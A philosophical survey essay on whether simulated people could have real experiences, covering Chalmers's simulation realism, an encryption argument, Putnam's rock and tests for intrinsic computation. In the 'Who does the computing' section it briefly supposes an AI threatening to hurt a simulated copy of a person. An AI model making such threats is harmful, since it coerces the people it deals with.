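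The choice of units and the habit of reserving the word "real" for our own world are conventions, but the causal order of the computer's states is not. If simulated events are real only when those states have the right causal order, then their reality depends on how a machine in the host world works, and relabelling can't make them real.

### A point of view for the moon

The objection about the simulated moon's point of view applies even to a program with the right causal order. The commenter who had used the phrase "from the moon's point of view" withdrew it, but then had trouble explaining why the motion was real without using that phrase or "if the moon observes". The commenter concluded that the explanation had relied on the phrase more than it seemed to.

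The label argument holds that "inside" and "outside" mark only the speaker's position, which requires a possible speaker on each side. In the universe of the two spheres there is nobody to say "here". In Ruth's there is a program that produces the sentence "I'm here in the kitchen". If saying this in the relevant sense takes an experiencing subject, anyone making the argument has assumed that Ruth is one. If it doesn't, a recorded announcement at a railway station can say "here" as well as she can, and being able to say it is no evidence of experience.

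A computationalist can reply that brain activity like Ruth's is what makes somebody a subject, and that running the program reproduces whatever matters in it. If so, the simulated world has an inhabitant with a point of view, and it is parochial to dismiss her pain because it is in the simulation. But the reason to think she has a point of view comes entirely from computationalism. The label argument only works against people who would otherwise reject her pain because of where it occurs.

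Philosophers sometimes make the assumption openly. Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, defines a simulation scenario as one in which a program generates a subject's experiences by simulating an ordinary subject and her surroundings. He assumes that this is possible a priori, meaning we can't rule it out by reasoning alone, and then argues from the evidence that he probably isn't in such a scenario. This modest assumption is enough for his purpose, but it leaves open whether any program would in fact generate experience.

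dfranke also argues from the first-person point of view, in the opposite direction. Suppose that a silicon simulator has qualia, but the wrong ones for a human being, and that we live in it. How would we know that anything was wrong? dfranke answers that our qualia make sense. On a scorching day, a person feels hot, goes indoors and can explain why. With the qualia of a computer chip, she might feel purple instead, and wouldn't be able to say why purple had driven her indoors.

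Commenters replied that someone who had always felt purple in the heat would call the feeling "hot" and dislike it. dfranke maintained that if people had one sort of qualia and behaved as though they had another, the simulation would go haywire. This doesn't fit with the rest of the post, where dfranke accepts that a program could predict everything a person says and does without having any of her qualia. If so, the program determines what the simulated people say and do, and they will go indoors and complain of the heat whatever the chips feel. One commenter pressed this point, arguing that if a simulator without qualia can sort tastes into pleasant and unpleasant, a person's ability to sort them isn't evidence that she has qualia.

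dfranke concludes that we could be living in a simulation only if the simulator physically contained a human brain, perhaps one in a vat with artificial inputs, as in the film *The Matrix*. dfranke accepts that this is possible and says that Bostrom's argument gives us no reason to expect it.

### An argument from encryption

*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, a paper by Wegloop and Vach from outside the forum, uses the problem of encoding to argue against simulated experience. Wegloop and Vach imagine a person in a room with a screen, speakers, a camera and a microphone. One computer file determines what she sees and hears, and another records what she does. They then imagine a program that, given the first file, always produces the same second file as she would. They dispute the assumption that such a program has the same experiences "on the inside" as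 she does because it behaves identically on the outside.

They use a form of encryption that allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In their simplified version, the key is a prime number p. To encrypt a bit x, which is either 0 or 1, one adds a multiple of the key, so the encrypted number is x + p × q for some whole number q. To decrypt it, one divides by the key and keeps the remainder. If the multiples are well chosen, the same number can hide different bits under different keys:

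| Encrypted number | Bit under key 3 | Bit under key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

Computers build their calculations out of simple operations on bits, and arithmetic can do the same operations on the encrypted numbers. For example, NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, becomes 1 − x. The encrypted number 10 stands for 1 under key 3 and 0 under key 5. Applying NOT to it gives −9, which has remainder 0 under key 3 and 1 under key 5, so both bits are flipped correctly. Wegloop and Vach work through a small circuit with nine encrypted inputs. Its output is −1,223,600,000, which decrypts to 1 under key 3 and 0 under key 5, the right answers for the two sets of inputs.

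One input file might show somebody asking "What is your name?" and another might show a cat playing with yarn. A single encrypted file can stand for both, given two suitable keys. A computer runs the encrypted version of the person program on that file once. The output shows her response to the question when decrypted with one key and her response to the cat when decrypted with the other.

If identical behaviour guarantees identical experience, the run should produce both the experience of being asked one's name and the experience of watching a cat. Wegloop and Vach add the assumption that an experience depends only on the program and its input, not on who prepared the input or how. Then one run would have to be identical to two different experiences, which is a contradiction. If the added assumption is dropped, they say, the same encrypted file might come from a random number generator,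 and nobody could tell which copy would lead to which experience. They conclude that consciousness can't be simulated, with or without this assumption.

The second half of this argument is weak, because not knowing how to produce an experience doesn't make it impossible to produce. The first half works only against people who think that behaviour is enough for experience. Bostrom made clear that he doesn't need that assumption, since he asks that a simulation reproduce the brain's computational processes in fine detail. The encrypted program reproduces the person's behaviour by multiplying and subtracting large numbers, so someone who thinks internal processes matter can deny that it has her experiences and still accept that the original program does. Wegloop and Vach accept that there might be reasons other than similar behaviour to link a program with an experience. They also allow that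 simulations might have experiences quite unlike those of the people they simulate, so their title overstates what they claim to have shown.

A computationalist could also deny the contradiction. Each encrypted number in the table carries a pair of bits, and each step of the calculation updates both. On this reading, the computer runs the person program twice at the same time, and there are two experiences, neither of which is identical to the whole run. The paper mentions that the method could support two simultaneous video calls with the number of program runs normally needed for one call. Wegloop and Vach consider a broad version of this reply, on which a computation creates every experience that someone can interpret it as simulating. They reject it because it would give experiences to a shaken box of sand. The narrower reply doesn't have this implication, because the arithmetic preserves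 both sets of bits whatever the inputs are.

However, 2 also works as a key, because every whole number is either odd or even. Under that key, the nine inputs in the worked example decrypt to 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Nobody chose these values, but the circuit processes them correctly too. If the circuit were the person program, a computationalist who counted two experiences would have to explain why there wasn't a third, perhaps of looking at visual noise.

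The example is also a problem for the parent and child reply, which locates simulated events by their simulated addresses, because here the addresses depend on the key. Anyone who says that the woman "inside" the simulation is watching a cat has to specify which key they are using to read the simulation.

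## People who live in a simulated world, and what is real for them

Imagine a woman named Nadia whose brain has floated in a tank since before she was born. A computer simulates a town, including a body for her, and cables carry signals from the simulated eyes and skin to her brain. When her brain sends signals for walking, the simulated legs walk. One day she points across the simulated park and says, "There is a tree." She seems to be wrong, because the only things near her are a tank and laboratory equipment.

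The philosopher David Chalmers used to find this obvious too. But in *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), an essay for the film's official website, he argues that she is right. He gives an argument for the parent and child reply's assertion that a simulated world has its own reality. If the argument works for Nadia's tree, it might also work for Ruth's pain. However, Ruth's brain is part of the program, while Nadia has a biological brain and hardly anyone doubts that she has experiences.

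### Why Nadia is right about the tree

Nadia learned the word "tree" from things in the simulated park, and no tree outside the computer has affected her. Chalmers thinks her word refers to the things she has been in contact with, which are patterns of bits. He compares this to Twin Earth, the philosopher Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet where a different chemical, XYZ, fills the lakes. People there use "water" for XYZ, so they are right when they point at a lake and say "water". Likewise, Nadia is right when she says there is a tree in the park, because she means a digital tree and the park has one.

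This holds only if she has always lived in the simulation. Chalmers describes someone who was connected to a simulation only yesterday and now believes he is in a casino in Las Vegas. He is wrong, because he learned the name "Las Vegas" outside the simulation and still uses it to mean the city in Nevada.

Chalmers says that, assuming we don't live in a simulation ourselves, the virtual hands in a computer exist but are not hands. Likewise, he doesn't claim that a simulated tree is a tree in our sense of the word. Beisbart points out that saying a virtual cat exists isn't very informative until someone explains what the cat is. Chalmers answers that it is a digital object, which consists of computational processes.

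It may still seem that a pattern of bits could only represent a tree. Chalmers's reply is a form of structuralism, the view that physical things are defined by how they relate to one another and what they do. Physicists describe an electron by its effects on other things, and don't say what it is apart from them. Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his 2022 book, gives a short version of the argument:

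1. Photons are whatever plays the photon role.
2. If we are in a simulation, digital entities play the photon role.
3. So if we are in a simulation, photons are digital entities.

If physicists discovered bits underneath quarks, we would still think that trees exist, and we would say that they consist of bits, just as we already say that they consist of atoms. Chalmers thinks it makes no difference whether somebody set up the bits as a simulation, as long as they have the right pattern of causes and effects. He thinks a computer really has this pattern, because some states of the hardware bring about others. In his example, virtual germs cause virtual disease.

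The same reasoning works for "wet". Rain in Nadia's town consists of digital objects that fall from digital clouds, soak into coats, make them heavier and evaporate in the sun. If being wet means having soaked up something that behaves this way, her coat is wet. The laboratory carpet is dry, because people in the laboratory use the word for something else. But "wet" can also describe the cold, clammy feeling on the back of Nadia's neck. In her case, the brain in the tank produces that feeling, not the structure of the coat.

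The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that Nadia's experience is inaccurate. The tree looks twenty metres away, but nothing in the computer is at that distance from her. Chalmers's 2024 reply to critics, *The Simulation Hypothesis*, distinguishes two kinds of content in her experience. Edenic content, named after the Garden of Eden, presents the leaves as having a simple, primitive greenness and the tree as standing in an absolute space that contains everything. Chalmers accepts that this content is false in a simulation, but he thinks it is false outside one too, because science has found no such greenness in leaves and, according to relativity, distance depends on the frame of reference. He thinks the other kind, ordinary content, is true as long as something plays the roles of green and distance. Horgan accepts a similar account of judgements about colour but not about space. Both philosophers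 assume that Nadia has experiences and disagree only about whether they are accurate.

### Where the account relies on experience

At several points in his argument, Chalmers assumes that someone is having experiences. In the 2003 essay, he says that the processes behind a simulated object must be connected in the right way to our experiences of it. If nobody is connected to a computer simulation in this way, he writes, it is "simply a simulation".

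Nadia meets this condition because of her cables. Ruth meets it only if she has experiences, so on this account we would have to know whether she feels anything before we could say whether her kitchen is more than a simulation. Arguing that her pain must be real because her table leg is real would therefore be circular.

Experience also helps to define distance. According to Chalmers, distance is whatever plays a three-part role: things change position continuously when they move, interact more when they are closer, and tend to cause experiences of being a certain distance away. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke tests this by imagining a world with two dimensions of space, where sounds can move from one pitch to another and affect only other sounds of similar pitch. Pitch meets the conditions on motion and interaction, but Peacocke denies that it is a third dimension of space. Chalmers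 answers that if pitch also caused our experiences of the third dimension, and always had, we would say we had discovered what that dimension consists of. He finds the case less clear if pitch didn't cause such experiences.

Chalmers wonders whether an account of space could leave out experience altogether. If it could, Ruth's table leg might be real whether or not she feels anything, so its reality would not be evidence that she does.

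### Why "pain" is different from "tree"

Chalmers thinks that some words, such as "friend", "action" and "experience", keep the same reference in a simulation, so they mean the same for Nadia as for us. When she says that she has friends, she isn't talking about digital objects that play the role of friends, so she is mistaken if nobody in the town has a mind. In *The Matrix*, most of the people Neo meets have bodies in tanks like his, but Agent Smith is purely a program. Chalmers says that whether Smith is conscious depends on whether computation is enough for consciousness, and he stays neutral on that in the essay.

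"Pain" isn't on his list, but it should be, since it names an experience. If its reference did change as that of "tree" does, Ruth's "Ow, that hurts" would be true as long as something in the program played the role of pain, by making her pull her foot away and complain. Everyone already agrees that the program contains something like that.

A review of Chalmers's book *Reality+* makes a similar complaint about his treatment of tables. A sceptic who doubts that there are tables could invent the word "tabby" for anything that plays the causal role of a table. She could know that there are tabbies, but she never doubted that. Chalmers can reply that being a table is just playing that role. This is plausible for tables, but he doesn't believe the same of pain, because he thinks consciousness can't be analysed in terms of function.

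Chalmers's reply to Horgan doesn't help with pain either. When scientists denied that leaves have a primitive greenness, people could still say that the leaves look green to someone. We can't treat the hurtfulness of pain the same way, because the question is about how pain seems to the person who has it. An illusionist could say that pain's felt quality, like primitive greenness, never existed as it seems to, but a realist like Chalmers can't.

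### One toe and perhaps two pains

Chalmers raises a further problem about cases like Nadia's. If surgeons in the simulated town open her simulated skull, they should find a brain. He thinks the programmers would naturally simulate one and keep its state matched to that of the brain in the tank. If both brains start in matching states and always receive the same inputs, they will stay matched, barring randomness.

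Suppose Nadia stubs her toe. If computationalists are right, there may be two minds and two pains, but if Searle is right, there is only one pain, and it belongs to the brain in the tank. Chalmers says the one-mind view is closer to our ordinary conception of reality, but he doesn't rule out two minds. The toe and the table leg are the same either way, and so is everything anyone in the town says. We therefore can't work out how many pains there are from the fact that the toe and the table leg are real.

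The simulated brain in Nadia's skull is in the same situation as Ruth's. Suppose technicians disconnect the tank one night and let the simulated brain control the body alone, and the neighbours notice nothing. A computationalist would say that somebody still feels pain when the toe hits the table, and Searle would say that nobody does.

The philosopher Grace Helton suggested to Chalmers that many simulations might contain a single conscious person surrounded by zombies, beings that behave like us but have no experiences. Such simulations might need fewer resources to run, and they would avoid causing needless suffering. Chalmers agrees that structuralism, his account of the physical world, does little to rule out this possibility, because he rejects structuralism about consciousness.

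He doubts that we are likely to be in a simulation of this kind, even if most simulations are. Imagine one simulation with a billion conscious people, and a million others that each contain one conscious person and 999,999,999 zombies. Those million simulations contain only a million conscious people in total, so a conscious person is a thousand times more likely to be in the first simulation. This reassures Nadia, who knows that she is conscious, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether Ruth is.

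### Harnad on goggles and coconuts

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks the whole approach rests on a confusion. In *12 Points on Confusing Virtual Reality with Reality* (2022), he defines computation as manipulating symbols according to their shapes, regardless of what they mean. A simulation is a computation that people can interpret as describing something, such as a melting ice cube. Virtual reality also requires equipment, such as goggles and gloves, that turns the computer's output into sights and sensations for a person. She may feel an ice cube melting in her hand, but there is no ice cube, only symbols that she can interpret as one.

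In a post written three months earlier, about an interview with Chalmers, Harnad notes that someone wearing virtual-reality goggles and gloves can handle a simulated coconut. A programmer could also simulate the goggles, the gloves and the wearer, but then nobody would be wearing anything, and the result would be more simulation, not virtual reality. Harnad thinks that science-fiction enthusiasts, and apparently Chalmers, have overlooked this difference. He says they are lost in a "hermeneutic hall of mirrors", mistaking symbols that they can interpret as people for actual people.

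The warning is useful because a discussion that starts with someone like Nadia can easily end up being about someone like Ruth. But Chalmers distinguished the two cases in 2003. He wrote that we could be in a simulation with no separate brain attached only if computationalism is true. He also agrees with Harnad that, in the language of people outside the simulation, a simulated coconut isn't a coconut.

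Harnad and Chalmers disagree about what the computer contains. Harnad thinks it contains symbols, which a user has to interpret as a coconut. Chalmers thinks a computer implements a program only if its physical states cause one another in the pattern the program specifies, and that this doesn't depend on anyone interpreting them. If he is right, a digital coconut is more than an interpretation of symbols. His answer depends on there being a fact about which computation a machine carries out, and the encryption example showed that this can be hard to establish.

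Harnad's argument about feeling is weaker. In another post from 2022, he writes that a computer can simulate what a creature does but can't produce feeling by simulating it, since simulated feeling is no more feeling than simulated wetness is wet. This repeats the comparison with the storm and lacks the same premise. He also argues that it is incoherent to suppose that one is part of a simulation, because symbols need a real mind to interpret them. But computationalists deny that Ruth needs anyone to interpret her program in order to be a person.

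### If only connected brains can live in a simulation

Summers and Arvan (2021) argue in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments* that Nadia's way of living in a simulation may be the only one. They start from two theories of consciousness that Chalmers has taken seriously. According to panpsychism, experience, or something that gives rise to it, is a basic feature of matter, like mass or charge. According to panqualityism, qualities such as redness exist throughout the physical world, and conscious beings can experience them.

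Summers and Arvan combine these theories with a distinction between analogue and digital devices. The mercury in an old thermometer expands continuously as it gets warmer, but a digital simulation of the thermometer only stores numbers that represent the expansion. They cite evidence that brains are analogue too. The size of a nerve impulse can matter, as well as whether it occurs, and neurons influence one another through continuously varying electric fields. If experience depends on these continuous physical quantities, a digital simulation of a brain might have no experiences, or only incoherent ones.

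In that case, anyone in a simulation who has experiences like ours has a brain outside it. Summers and Arvan doubt that an advanced civilisation would connect many brains to lives as dull and painful as ours often are, so they think we probably don't live in a simulation. Their argument relies on a guess about what such a civilisation would want.

They also argue that Chalmers is "half-right and half-wrong". If Nadia says her neighbour is in pain, her sentence is true if "pain" refers to a structural feature of the simulated neighbour, but false if it refers to the kind of experience Nadia has when she stubs her toe. They think a defender of Chalmers could rely on the structural meaning, but Chalmers had ruled out that defence in 2003, when he said that "experience" means the same inside a simulation as outside.

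These theories give fairly weak support to doubts about digital minds. If experience is a basic feature of matter, the matter in computer chips has it too, so panpsychists would have to explain why particles in a neuron combine to make a mind and those in a chip do not. Continuous signals in the brain might show only that a good simulation needs very small steps. Summers and Arvan don't commit to either theory, and they accept that substrate independence could be true even if one of the theories is.

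In the Future of Life Institute's interview *David Chalmers on Reality+*, Chalmers says that even if the physics of our world turned out to be continuous, we could still be in a simulation that runs on an analogue computer. Summers and Arvan, who had considered such machines, point out that existing ones work with voltage, frequency and phase, not mass or spin. They suspect that the only analogue device able to reproduce our experiences would be an actual brain.

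### Chalmers's separate case for simulated minds

Chalmers believes that a simulated person like Ruth would be conscious, but he argues for this separately, with a thought experiment in which silicon chips gradually replace someone's neurons. Godfrey-Smith (2023), discussing the same book, also treats substrate independence as a separate topic, one that bears on what kinds of simulation we might inhabit. Chalmers thinks the laws of nature rule out a zombie that functions exactly as a conscious person does, though he isn't certain. So he can deny that pain is just a matter of structure and still expect pain wherever the right structure occurs.

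Chalmers is much less confident that simulated people could be conscious than his defence of simulated trees might suggest. In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, he calls substrate independence a "non-obvious" assumption of Bostrom's argument, and says one possible conclusion is instead that conscious simulated people are impossible. In the interview, he puts the chance that conscious, humanlike simulations are possible at 50% or a little more. He would keep some people in biological form in case simulated people aren't conscious, because a future that contained only intelligent zombies would be "rather awful".

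Chalmers's argument that simulated trees are real also applies to Ruth's table leg, the damage to her toe and whatever makes her say "ow", but not to her feeling of pain. If she does have feelings, for some other reason, then Chalmers has shown that she is right that she stubbed her toe on a real table leg.

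## The rock that can be read as running any program

Chalmers's claim that a digital tree exists and the computationalist's claim that Ruth feels her stubbed toe both require that the computer really carries out the program. If carrying out the program is just one way of describing what the machine does, then "this computer runs Ruth" is also only a label, and the argument for her pain fails. The doubt starts with a single logic gate, a small circuit with two inputs and one output. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes a gate whose output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

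| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The same gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, if 5 volts means 1, and OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1, if 0 volts means 1. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, the physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica (2023) counts eight readings of such a device, because one can choose separately what the two states mean for each input and for the output. Four are versions of AND and four are versions of OR.

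### Seven minutes in the life of a rock

Putnam, the inventor of Twin Earth, did more than almost anyone to make computationalism popular in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1988 he turned against it, with an argument that every ordinary object carries out every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. Putnam's example has the states A and B and alternates between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out how a rock comes to match it:

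1. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly, so its complete physical state, down to the last particle, is never the same twice.
2. Group all the complete states that the rock passes through in the first minute and call the group s1. Do the same for the other six minutes, up to s7.
3. Put s1, s3, s5 and s7 together and call the result a. Put s2, s4 and s6 together and call the result b.
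4. Let a stand for A and b for B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

The same method works for any sequence. If a run of Ruth's program has a billion steps, one divides the seven minutes into a billion intervals and matches each with a step. The only requirement is that the rock never be in the same state twice during that time. Searle made a similar claim in 1992 about the wall behind him. Shagrir recounts in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that Searle took the wall to be implementing the word processor WordStar.

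The computer scientist Mark Bishop turned this into an argument about experience, which he calls "Dancing with Pixies". If carrying out the right computation is enough for experience, and a rock carries out every computation, then the rock has every experience, and so do clouds, rivers and the economy. Bishop thinks this is absurd and concludes that computationalism is false. In *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), he relies on a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time any open physical system goes through the same series of states as a program does on one particular run. If that series were enough for Ruth's pain, the rock would be in pain.

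*Simulation hypothesis and substrate-independence of mental states* describes a version with sand. Someone blows on a pile of sand from different angles and, by trial and error, compiles a dictionary that pairs every possible mental state of a brain with an arrangement of the grains. Then the wind blows on the pile instead. It seems absurd that this would produce a mind, but the example differs importantly from Putnam's, in which the rock matches one sequence of states that has already happened. If a pile of sand responded to every possible breath as a brain responds to every possible input, it would be very unusual, and a computationalist might reasonably wonder whether it had a mind.

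### What the rock would have done

Chalmers accepts that the rock's states can be grouped in this way. He denies that this shows the rock is running the automaton, because the grouping covers only the states the rock actually went through.

If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock would have shaken and entered a state outside the seven groups. To implement the automaton, a machine must go from a to b reliably, however it came to be in a, and Putnam's rock does so only in the exact surroundings it had that day. The automaton's rule may also cover states that a particular run never reaches. If the rule takes C to D, the machine must have a state that counts as C, and it must be one from which the machine would have gone on to D. Putnam's construction doesn't specify any such state.

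Chalmers then shows that the construction is easy to repair. The rock needs only a clock and a dial. The clock is any part that reliably passes through a series of states without repeating, and the dial is any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it, such as a mark on the surface. Each dial position corresponds to a different starting point for the automaton, and the clock's ticks stand for the states that follow from it. With enough dial positions, every state of the automaton has a counterpart, and every transition would occur if the rock were in the right state. The counterfactual requirement therefore excludes a plain rock, but not a rock with a clock and a dial.

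For this reason Chalmers also requires states to have parts. A state of what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of values, like the contents of a row of memory cells. To implement one, a physical system needs a separate part for each value, and the parts have to affect one another as the automaton's rule requires for every combination of values. Logos con carne's *Causal Topology* (2019) quotes Chalmers as saying that finite automata of this kind are no more powerful than ordinary ones. An unstructured automaton with enough states can give the same outputs, so the added requirement is about how the machine is organised.

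A small example shows how much it requires. Ten cells form a ring, and each is either on or off. At each step, a cell turns on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on, and off otherwise. If only cell 1 is on at the start, only cells 2 and 10 are on after one step, and only cells 3 and 9 after two. The ten cells have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns.

Putnam's method can match the rock to this ring for seven steps. The rock's state in the first minute stands for "cell 1 on", its state in the second minute for "cells 2 and 10 on", and so on. This covers six of the ring's 1,024 transitions. It leaves out, for example, that if cell 5 had also been on at the start, cells 2, 4, 6 and 10 would have come on next. The rock has no part that corresponds to cell 5 and could be switched on.

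Adding a clock and a dial with up to 1,024 positions covers every pattern, but each pattern is still a label for the combined state of the clock and dial. One can't switch on cell 5 without changing the other nine, because no separate part of the device corresponds to cell 5.

Suppose someone tries to meet this requirement by choosing ten grains of the rock and counting a warm grain as "on". Under the rule, a cell turns off when both its neighbours are on, but a grain between two warm grains gets warmer. To match the whole ring, the grains would have to meet 1,024 × 10 = 10,240 conditions, one for each cell in each pattern. If ten parts of a rock responded to one another at random, the chance that they would meet all of these would be one in 2¹⁰²⁴⁰, or less than one in 10³⁰⁸². That figure assumes that one fixes the parts and their two states beforehand. Someone who could regroup each grain's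 states in any way after seeing what the rock did would have many more ways to meet the conditions.

### Does the gate compute AND or OR?

These conditions don't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR. It has a separate part for each value, and all four rows of its table remain true no matter which inputs it actually receives, so it meets Chalmers's conditions for both. The ring has the same ambiguity. Reading "on" as "off" and "off" as "on" in every cell gives a different rule, under which a cell turns on when its neighbours match. As Stoica points out, Chalmers accepts that one system can implement more than one computation.

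A computationalist can answer that the ambiguity is harmless. AND and OR differ here only in which voltage is called 1, and the output voltage depends on the input voltages in the same way under either reading. If Ruth's pain consists in how the states of her brain depend on one another, it doesn't matter whether an engineer labels a high voltage 1 or 0.

The answer doesn't work for every case. Suppose a gate has three voltage levels, and its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only "high" counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If "medium" and "high" both count as 1, it computes OR. "High" means 1 in both readings, but they group the voltages differently. When one input is high and the other medium, the inputs differ on the first reading (1 and 0) but match on the second (1 and 1). Renaming 0 and 1 can't make different inputs match. The gate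 therefore carries out two computations that are in different states at the same time.

Shagrir thinks this kind of simultaneous implementation counts against the idea that computation is enough for a mind, because one system might implement two automata that should go with different minds. That would be a serious difficulty, but a much smaller one than Putnam's, since a machine with two readings might have two minds, while a rock with every reading would have all of them. Bishop and Nasuto concede in a footnote that the number of consistent readings falls as a system becomes more complex, but add that the remaining readings still depend on a choice of what the voltages mean.

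Ruth's program also takes in and gives out information, and a rock does neither in the right way. In a 2009 paper that Stoica discusses, Godfrey-Smith argued that this is less of an obstacle than it seems. He argued that suitable sensors and motors could connect a sufficiently complex system to the world so that it carried out the same computations as a conscious human. Different connections would produce a different human-like mind. He concluded that the usual definitions are too loose and thought tighter ones would help.

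### Six coins and sixty-four answers

Stoica thinks the ambiguity is total even in an ordinary computer that works exactly as intended. He considers a program that keeps its input in memory, on a machine with a clock that never returns to an earlier value. Different inputs then produce different histories, which never merge. One can swap the names of any two histories from beginning to end, so that what the machine does with input 1 counts as what it does with input 2, and vice versa. The swap covers all possible inputs, so Stoica can accept Chalmers's point about counterfactuals. He concludes that the final state for one input is equally the final state for any other.

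Stoica supports this with a program that readers can run. Two friends want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide the coins. The program checks only one of them, in which one friend gets everything, and outputs a difference of 60 cents. He then applies a formula to this output to get the result for any other division. The formula amounts to subtracting twice the value of each coin that changes hands. If the 25-cent coin and a 5-cent coin go to the other friend, the result is 60 − 2 × (25 + 5) = 0, so this division is fair. Stoica says the program had checked all 64 divisions in parallel, with 63 of the results encrypted.

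But applying the formula means adding up the coins, which was the whole task. Stoica anticipates the complaint that his formula simply undoes one calculation and does another, and replies that he applies it directly, in a single step. However many steps it takes, the formula contains the values of the coins, and whoever uses it has to do a new sum for each division. Stoica himself says that getting all the answers takes time proportional to their number, so nobody saves any work by using the supposedly hidden results.

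Stoica also ignores the requirement about parts, since his swaps can turn any whole state of the machine into any other. He rejects the requirement because a universal machine can imitate machines with many more internal states than it has, which he argues would be impossible if the parts of the two machines had to correspond. A defender of Chalmers can say that one part of the imitated machine may correspond to a group of cells in the imitating machine. Stoica answers that there is no limit to what people can call a group. He allows that a mind might need more structure than computer science demands, but thinks an ordinary computer couldn't have a mind in that case.

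Stoica ends by asking readers to treat their own minds as evidence. If your mind were a computation, he argues, your brain would also be carrying out vast numbers of other minds, nearly all of them wildly inconsistent, and you would almost certainly be one of those. Your beliefs are fairly consistent, so he concludes that your mind is not a computation, and that someone who started at 50% should end up almost certain of this. The calculation counts every renaming of the brain's states equally as a mind, which Chalmers denies. Stoica also admits that a simulated person with consistent beliefs could follow the same reasoning, conclude that she was not a computation, and be wrong.

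### Who does the computing

Some people accept that every reading is as good as any other and conclude that threats to hurt simulated people are empty. Suppose an AI threatens to hurt a simulated copy of you. Under the usual reading, the signals in its chips represent you suffering, but under another rule the same signals represent you enjoying a holiday. If both readings are equally real, the AI can only choose which one to display. Even the digit "1" would contain a woman called Alice, given the rule that "1" stands for her whole life. Running a simulation would then add nothing to the world, because every possible mind would already exist in the objects around us.

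The problem is that the rule about Alice contains all the information about her, and the digit adds none. People can learn new things about Alice, such as her favourite ice cream, from a computer that really simulates her, but not from a pebble that someone reads as Alice, because they have to work out her life by some other means before they can write down the reading.

One can turn this into a test by comparing the shortest proof that Alice prefers vanilla with the shortest proof that may also cite the machine's states and the laws it obeys. If the machine is doing the computation, the second proof should be much shorter. A real simulation of Alice passes this test, but the pebble doesn't. Stoica's coin program passes for the division it checked but seems to fail for the other 63.

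Critics of the test object that the length of a proof depends on the language chosen for it. Defenders reply that translating between languages adds only a fixed amount to the length, which matters less as the computation gets longer. This is a fair reply for anything the size of a brain. The test is still an awkward basis for a theory of pain, because it isn't clear why being in a state that would shorten a proof should cause pain. It is better evidence about where the computing happens, which for the rock is in the head of whoever draws up the list of labels.

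### Changing one part and watching the rest

Bishop and Nasuto argue that a computational description depends on an observer, however much structure the system has. They defend a recent argument by Alexander Lerchner, who uses the term "abstraction fallacy" for treating such a description as if it were a physical process. Even when the description fits the mechanism closely, somebody has chosen which physical differences count as different states, where the system ends and which changes count as steps. Their example is a chess program that an artist connects to a strip of coloured lamps, so that the value of each piece sets the colour of a lamp. They think there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from what people use it for.

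Bishop and Nasuto disagree with philosophers who regard computation as something that an organised mechanism really does. They reply that even a map that fits the mechanism well is still only a map. In their view, experience requires a system that keeps itself going through its own metabolism, so that something is at stake for it. They leave open whether people could build such a system.

The chess example shows that whether a program is about chess depends on how it is used, but a computationalist doesn't need Ruth's program to be about anything. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and choosing between the scales doesn't change how warm the room is. Similarly, even if people have to choose how to describe a machine, what they describe need not depend on their choice.

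Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to identify what there is in the machine to describe by distinguishing implementing a computation from intrinsically realising it. A system implements a computation if its states can be matched to the computation's states in a way that holds for all the relevant inputs, not only on one run. It intrinsically realises the computation if the matched states are also the system's own, meaning physical differences that affect what the system does next. An experimenter could test for this by changing one of these states and watching the rest.

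Their example has two memory registers, x and y, and an input u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the old x and u differ and 0 if they match. Suppose x is 0, y is 1 and u is 1. Left alone, the machine goes to x = 1, y = 1. If an experimenter first sets y to 0, the machine goes to x = 0, y = 1. Each register is a real part of the machine that she can set, and the other register responds as the rule requires. A device that only stores the right list of outputs may have no part that behaves like y, and a rock that someone has matched to the registers after the fact has nothing for her to set.

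Ruth's program does well on this test. An engineer could pause it, find the number −47.35 that stands for a neuron's voltage, replace it with −44 and let the program continue. The neuron would now be over its threshold and affect the neurons downstream. None of this depends on anyone reading the numbers as voltages. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary computer realises the organisation of a brain, because that depends on its hardware as well as its program. Beisbart observes that the numbers move around in memory under instructions with no counterpart in the brain, which would be a reason to doubt that it does.

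Kanai and Ma also require that renaming the states makes no difference to the structure. By that standard, the two readings of the ordinary gate are one structure under two names, and nobody has to decide between AND and OR. The gate with three voltages is still ambiguous, because with either grouping, the groups that the inputs belong to fix the group of the output. Kanai and Ma allow that a system might have experience at more than one level of grouping at once. (Integrated information theory, which ties experience to a system's physical causes and effects, allows only one.)

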